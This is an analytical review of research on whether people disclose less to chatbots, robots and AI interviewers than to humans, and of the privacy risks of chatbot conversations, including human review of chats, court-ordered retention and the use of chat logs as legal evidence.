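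People who had been using ChatGPT for longer became less lonely when they stopped, relative to the one-day group, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping. This fits better with people gradually losing the habit of asking each other for help. If every hour with AI simply replaced an hour with people, heavier daily users would be expected to benefit more.

A similar trial with people who talk to a companion app every day would test displacement where it seems most likely. The result might depend on who else they have to talk to. Someone who has neglected their friends might start calling them again, while a housebound person with nobody to call might only lose their one daily conversation.

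## When do people tell a machine less than a person?

People often say less to a machine about ordinary matters, where they have little to fear from a human listener. They also say they would be less willing to reveal psychiatric symptoms to a chatbot than to a doctor in person. Some hold back because they distrust the company behind the machine, mostly by leaving out names and other identifying details. By 2026 they had reason to be careful, because contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations and lawyers were using chats as evidence in court.

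### An imagined consultation

The 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California suggested that people fear disclosure less when they think a program is listening. Abdallah Alsaad and colleagues expected medical chatbots to have a similar advantage but reported the opposite in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* They asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor face to face, with a doctor by text chat, or with a chatbot called MindGuideBot.

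The conversation was the same for everyone. It began with the patient feeling disconnected from friends and family, and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" A "yes" could be a sign of psychosis, which is heavily stigmatized, so a listener that can't judge should have been especially welcome.

Participants rated how willing they would be to disclose private information and how unconstrained they would feel. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine.

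| Imagined partner | Willing to disclose | Felt unconstrained | Thought it was a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.78 | 4.76 | 3.10 |
| Doctor, by text chat | 4.23 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 | 5.92 |

People were less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to the doctor face to face (d = 0.59). But they were also less willing to disclose to the doctor by chat than face to face, and this difference accounts for more than half of the gap. The remaining difference, between the chatbot and the doctor by chat, was not significant (p = 0.15). Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to confide in chatbots than in humans, but they showed this only for a human in the same room.

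The results do not show that the chatbot and the doctor by chat are equivalent either. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.8 points in the doctor's favor. Most people who saw the doctor's messages also seem to have thought a machine wrote them, perhaps because they were identical to the chatbot's. If so, most participants thought they were dealing with a machine in both cases, and a doctor they believed was human might have done better.

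Participants in this experiment only imagined disclosing a symptom. Most adults don't see or hear things that others don't, so most participants were guessing how they would talk about something they had never experienced. People also tend to prefer a human when the choice is hypothetical, as Hsu and colleagues found with avatars. Participants who imagined a face-to-face meeting weren't shown the doctor, so they may have pictured their own, whom they already trusted.

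Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people held back because they distrusted the chatbot, worried about their data or thought its empathy was not genuine. They did not measure any of these. People may also tell a doctor about hallucinations because a doctor can treat them. Someone who wants treatment may accept some embarrassment to get it, and may see no point in confiding in a chatbot that can't prescribe anything.

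### A person, a robot and a smart speaker

Stronger evidence comes from people who talked about their own lives. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, ran three experiments at the University of Glasgow. Each participant answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google smart speaker, in random order. The person was an experimenter who also secretly operated both machines. All three asked the same scripted questions, and the experimenter stayed silent while people answered him.

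| Average words per answer | Person | Robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (26 people) | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Second experiment (27 people) | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Third experiment (61 people) | 127 | 86 | 85 |

People gave the person longer answers in every experiment, although the difference in the first could easily be due to chance. In the third and largest experiment, they said nearly 50% more to the person than to the robot. They also felt they had disclosed more to the person, but that difference was smaller (3.63 against 3.26 out of 7).

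Longer answers were not more emotional, since the proportion of positive and negative language was about the same for the person and the machines in all three experiments. Laban and colleagues did not have anyone rate the answers for intimacy, so the experiments don't show which listener heard the more intimate ones.

People may give a person longer answers out of politeness. A one-sentence reply can seem rude to someone who sits opposite and nods, but few people worry about being curt with a smart speaker. In the third experiment the researchers made the robot nod every few seconds, but people still said less to it than to the person, by about as much as before. The nods were not timed to what people said, so a more responsive robot might have drawn longer answers. The same man played the human listener for all 114 participants, and people may have found him unusually easy to talk to.

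The questions were about studies, money, work, relationships and, in the third experiment, physical and mental health. Some could be sensitive, but people could choose a harmless answer to any of them, so they had little embarrassment to avoid. Talking to a machine also offered only limited privacy. Participants knew that the researchers were recording them whichever listener they had, and the experimenters said they would not actively listen to the conversations with the machines unless the sound stopped.

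These results are consistent with other experiments, in which people typed shorter answers to partners labeled AI. When people have little to hide, they seem to use more words with a human listener.

### More text from an AI interviewer

An AI can also collect more words than a person by asking more questions. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI or one of two trained interviewers, who had some experience but were not experts. The students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person. They described one time when they needed help with their studies and got it, and another when they needed help but didn't ask for it.

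| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time because it asked more than twice as many questions. It needed about 3 seconds per question, while the human interviewers took 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. Much of that advantage would disappear in a spoken interview. The researchers also partly determined the number of questions by setting a maximum of 44, which seven of the AI interviews reached.

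Individual answers were shorter with the AI, but neither the difference in length nor the difference in specificity was significant. Guven and colleagues point out that human interviewers could still have drawn answers that were up to about 0.7 points more specific.

None of these measures captures intimacy. A student can describe a trip to the library in several long, specific answers without revealing anything personal. Another might write only that they didn't ask for help because they were ashamed of being the slowest in the class. That answer would add little to the character count, but it might be the most useful line in the interview for a study of why students don't ask for help.

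The skipped questions are harder to interpret. Five students skipped a total of 22 questions, all in interviews with the AI. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward than refusing a person, that the AI interview may have felt more like a survey, or that its many follow-ups became repetitive. If the first explanation is right, students with human interviewers may have answered some questions they would rather have avoided, which gives researchers more answers but not necessarily more honest ones.

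The AI was a small model running on the researchers' own computers, far weaker than the best models of 2026. It malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers discarded its four interviews. A better model might ask fewer repetitive questions and get fuller answers. The human interviewers were also at a disadvantage, because the interview guide left out the friendly opening that normally helps them build rapport.

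### An AI on the telephone

Supporters of AI interviewers hope that they will do best on sensitive topics. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) tried one on members of an American survey panel, asking about subjects such as personal finances, crime and violence. Their evidence on comfort comes from 24 people who compared the AI with a human interviewer in a follow-up survey. Most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI, including six who said they were more comfortable. Nobody had said they were more comfortable with an earlier, clumsier version of the AI.

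Six people are too few to tell us much about the public, and these six were unusually willing respondents. The AI introduced itself as an AI at the start of each call, and of the 70 people who answered, 29 hung up during the introduction. Some would have hung up on a human too, but people who dislike talking to machines were probably less likely to reach the follow-up. A human interviewer conducted the follow-up, so some people may also have been reluctant to say that they preferred the AI.

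The researchers asked about comfort and did not test whether people disclosed more. Comfort can also make answers worse. Leybzon and colleagues noticed a couple of people giving the same answer to a series of questions without listening properly, and they suspect people feel freer to do this when no human is on the line. The three lead authors work for the company that built the interviewer, which is another reason to wait for a larger, independent trial.

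### Privacy from people and from companies

Researchers call privacy from friends, relatives and colleagues *horizontal* and privacy from companies, employers and governments *vertical*. A diary in a locked drawer offers both, but a chatbot can offer a good deal of horizontal privacy and very little vertical privacy.

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, most of whom mainly used Replika. Many felt safer confiding in the app than in people because it had no connection to anyone they knew. One said "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Another observed that people who give away a friend's secrets lose the friend. That risk keeps most people discreet, but it also shows that they are able to reveal what they were told.

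The same users were warier of the companies. One said they worried more about "the company behind it" than about the technology. Several used a false name with their companion or signed up with a separate email address, and others refused to share photographs, full names or social security numbers. They talked about their health, their families and sometimes sex, but tried to make sure nobody could connect those conversations to them.

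This strategy works less well than it seems. One user thought nobody could trace text back to its writer, but someone who mentions their job, their town and their mother's rare illness may be easy to identify without a name. Software that searches the web can quickly combine such details.

Some users weren't worried, because they trusted the company or thought their data was too unimportant to matter. Several were more afraid that the company would lose their conversations than that it would keep too much, because they valued the companion's memory of them. A chatbot that forgot everything would protect their privacy better, but they might no longer feel that it knew them.

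The 15 interviewees were all current users, some of them from a Replika forum, so the sample excludes people who had stopped using such apps because of privacy worries. The interviews show how users think about privacy but don't measure how much they hold back on average.

Privacy from institutions matters more at work. One participant in the pipe-sorting experiment by Pineda and colleagues said they would worry about their data in a real job because they would have "no idea where any of it is going". An employee could reasonably suspect that whatever they told the company's robot would reach their manager, in which case the robot would be less private than a discreet colleague.

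### What happened to the records

In 2025 and 2026, it became clearer who could read what people had told chatbots. OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* cites studies in which many users did not know they could opt out or did not understand how the option worked.

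Deleting a chatbot conversation did not always erase it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. But in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times was suing it for copyright infringement and the chats might be evidence. Most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not involved in the lawsuit. The requirement to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

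Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, from leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that these messages can include sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to read them, and adds that the European Union's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell users.

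OpenAI and some of its users disagree about whether it told them enough about privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users, who allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were. In another privacy suit, covered by MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that the user had agreed to terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties.

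Courts can also obtain chats. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that found 12 legal cases in which chat histories played a part. The Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police, companies and opponents in civil suits can seek. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026), written for a law firm, also describes chat records as a new source of evidence in civil cases.

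Twelve cases are very few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, though a newspaper will not have found every case. The risk is much higher for someone in the middle of a divorce, a custody dispute or a criminal investigation, who may also have the most to confide.

Legal confidentiality is the main difference between a chatbot and a professional. Since 1996, US federal courts have generally let patients keep what they tell a psychotherapist out of evidence, and clients have similar protection for what they tell a lawyer. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that conversations with a chatbot can feel private but lack this protection.

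*What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) gives the example of Bradley Heppner, who faced charges of securities fraud. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered him to hand over notes about his defense that he had drafted with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The order concerned legal notes, so it does not settle how a court would treat a conversation about drinking or despair, but people would be unwise to assume that a court would protect one.

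| Who might find out? | After telling a friend | After telling a therapist | After telling a company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People one knows | If the friend gossips | Rarely | If they get into the account |
| Strangers at a company | Rarely | Rarely | If staff or contractors review the chat |
| A court | From the friend's memory | Usually not | From an exact transcript |

### Does knowing this change what people say?

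The sealed-envelope surveys suggest that disclosure may depend less on whether someone could read the conversation later than on whether the speaker believes someone is listening now. Like a stranger on a train, a contractor who reads one chat among thousands doesn't know the speaker and is unlikely to meet them.

What a reader of the chat could do with it matters more than how kind the chatbot is. A user who fears that their conversation could reach an employer or a former spouse's lawyer has good reason to keep quiet, as does a soldier filling in an official health questionnaire.

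In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, including details about grief and trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations, but a few kept to text because they found it easier to reveal too much when speaking. Empathy did not always lower people's guard, as some became suspicious when sympathetic phrases seemed to replace real help.

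Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, tested whether people would remove identifying details if they had the chance. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, including any use they had hidden. One group submitted their answers unchanged. Another could edit the transcript freely first. The third could do the same with help from software that highlighted details such as names, dates and workplaces. The software offered to replace each detail with a label or something vaguer, such as "local school district" instead of the district's name.

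| Final transcripts | No editing | Free editing | Editing with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details per message | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Words per message | 17.7 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| Quality of answers (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

People who could edit freely left in about as many identifying details as people who could not edit at all. Some fixed typos or added information. People who were given editing suggestions removed 41% of the identifying details in their transcripts, and their answers were still about as long, clear and relevant. They evidently did not mind removing details that were pointed out to them.

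Some of the difference may have arisen before anyone edited anything. If people who received suggestions removed 41% of their details and ended with 0.107 per message, they must have started with about

0.107 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.18,

which is already fewer than the 0.247 in the group that could not edit. This is a rough estimate, and chance could explain the gap. But these participants knew from the start that software would check their answers for identifying details, which may have made them more careful.

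Having more control did not make people more comfortable sharing personal information. People's sense of privacy is also a poor guide to how much privacy they have, since the two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy (3.92 and 4.08 out of 5), but only one had become harder to identify.

Li and colleagues also asked everyone in the two editing groups for permission to keep their unedited transcripts. Participants could refuse without losing any pay, but all of them agreed. Perhaps they trusted these researchers and had edited only with later readers in mind, or perhaps they agreed out of habit, as people do with terms of service. The topic was only moderately sensitive, and people might be more protective of a transcript about an illness or a crime.

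None of these studies directly tests the effect of knowing about human review. Researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and the same sensitive questions, and tell a random half that staff might read the conversation later. They would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). They should also record which details people leave out, because the warning would protect people with little downside if they omitted only their names, but could do serious harm if they stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts.

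### Is it fair to encourage disclosure this way?

A chatbot that seems safe to confide in encourages people to believe that it will not judge them or gossip, which is mostly true. Its friendliness supports this belief, but can also easily lead people to believe that nobody else will know what they said, which may be false.

Companies can reply that users agreed to the terms and often benefit from the conversations. Many of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed knew a company held their data and thought the support was worth it. Telling them they had made a mistake would be patronizing. A lonely person who can talk openly every evening may reasonably care more about that than about a small chance that a contractor will read a few lines.

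But accepting terms when opening an account is different from deciding, months later, to describe an affair or an addiction. The trade is fair only if people know what they are giving up, and many don't know the default settings. A disclosure is also hard to take back. A friend can agree never to mention it again, but users may have no way to check whether a company has deleted its copy.

Researchers also use false beliefs to encourage disclosure. Laban and colleagues told participants that the robot worked by itself, although an experimenter was pressing the buttons. But an ethics committee had approved the experiments, participants knew they were being recorded, and the researchers promised to anonymize the recordings and explained the purpose of the study afterward. A company that profits from longer conversations has weaker reasons to protect people from saying too much, and users can't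 count on anyone explaining afterward what happened to their words.

A reasonable test is whether people would still have spoken if they had known who could read the conversation. Someone complaining about a noisy neighbor probably would have, but someone describing a relapse during a custody dispute might not. A service that invites that kind of disclosure but mentions the risk only in its terms of service is taking advantage of a misunderstanding.

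Designers can reduce the misunderstanding by making the system as private as users think it is. Guven and colleagues ran their interviewer on their own computers, so no outside company received the students' answers. Decades ago, some computer interviews let patients delete everything at the end. But even a privacy tool can create a new record. Li and colleagues' participants used software to help them remove identifying details, but it relied on OpenAI's models, and the researchers told them that OpenAI could store the data for up to 30 days.

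The easier option is to warn people when they start to confide. This is more honest than relying on terms that few users read, but it makes them choose between their privacy and the help they want. A person who has finally begun to describe suicidal thoughts might stop after reading that strangers could see the conversation. A service that kept no record would not need to give that warning.
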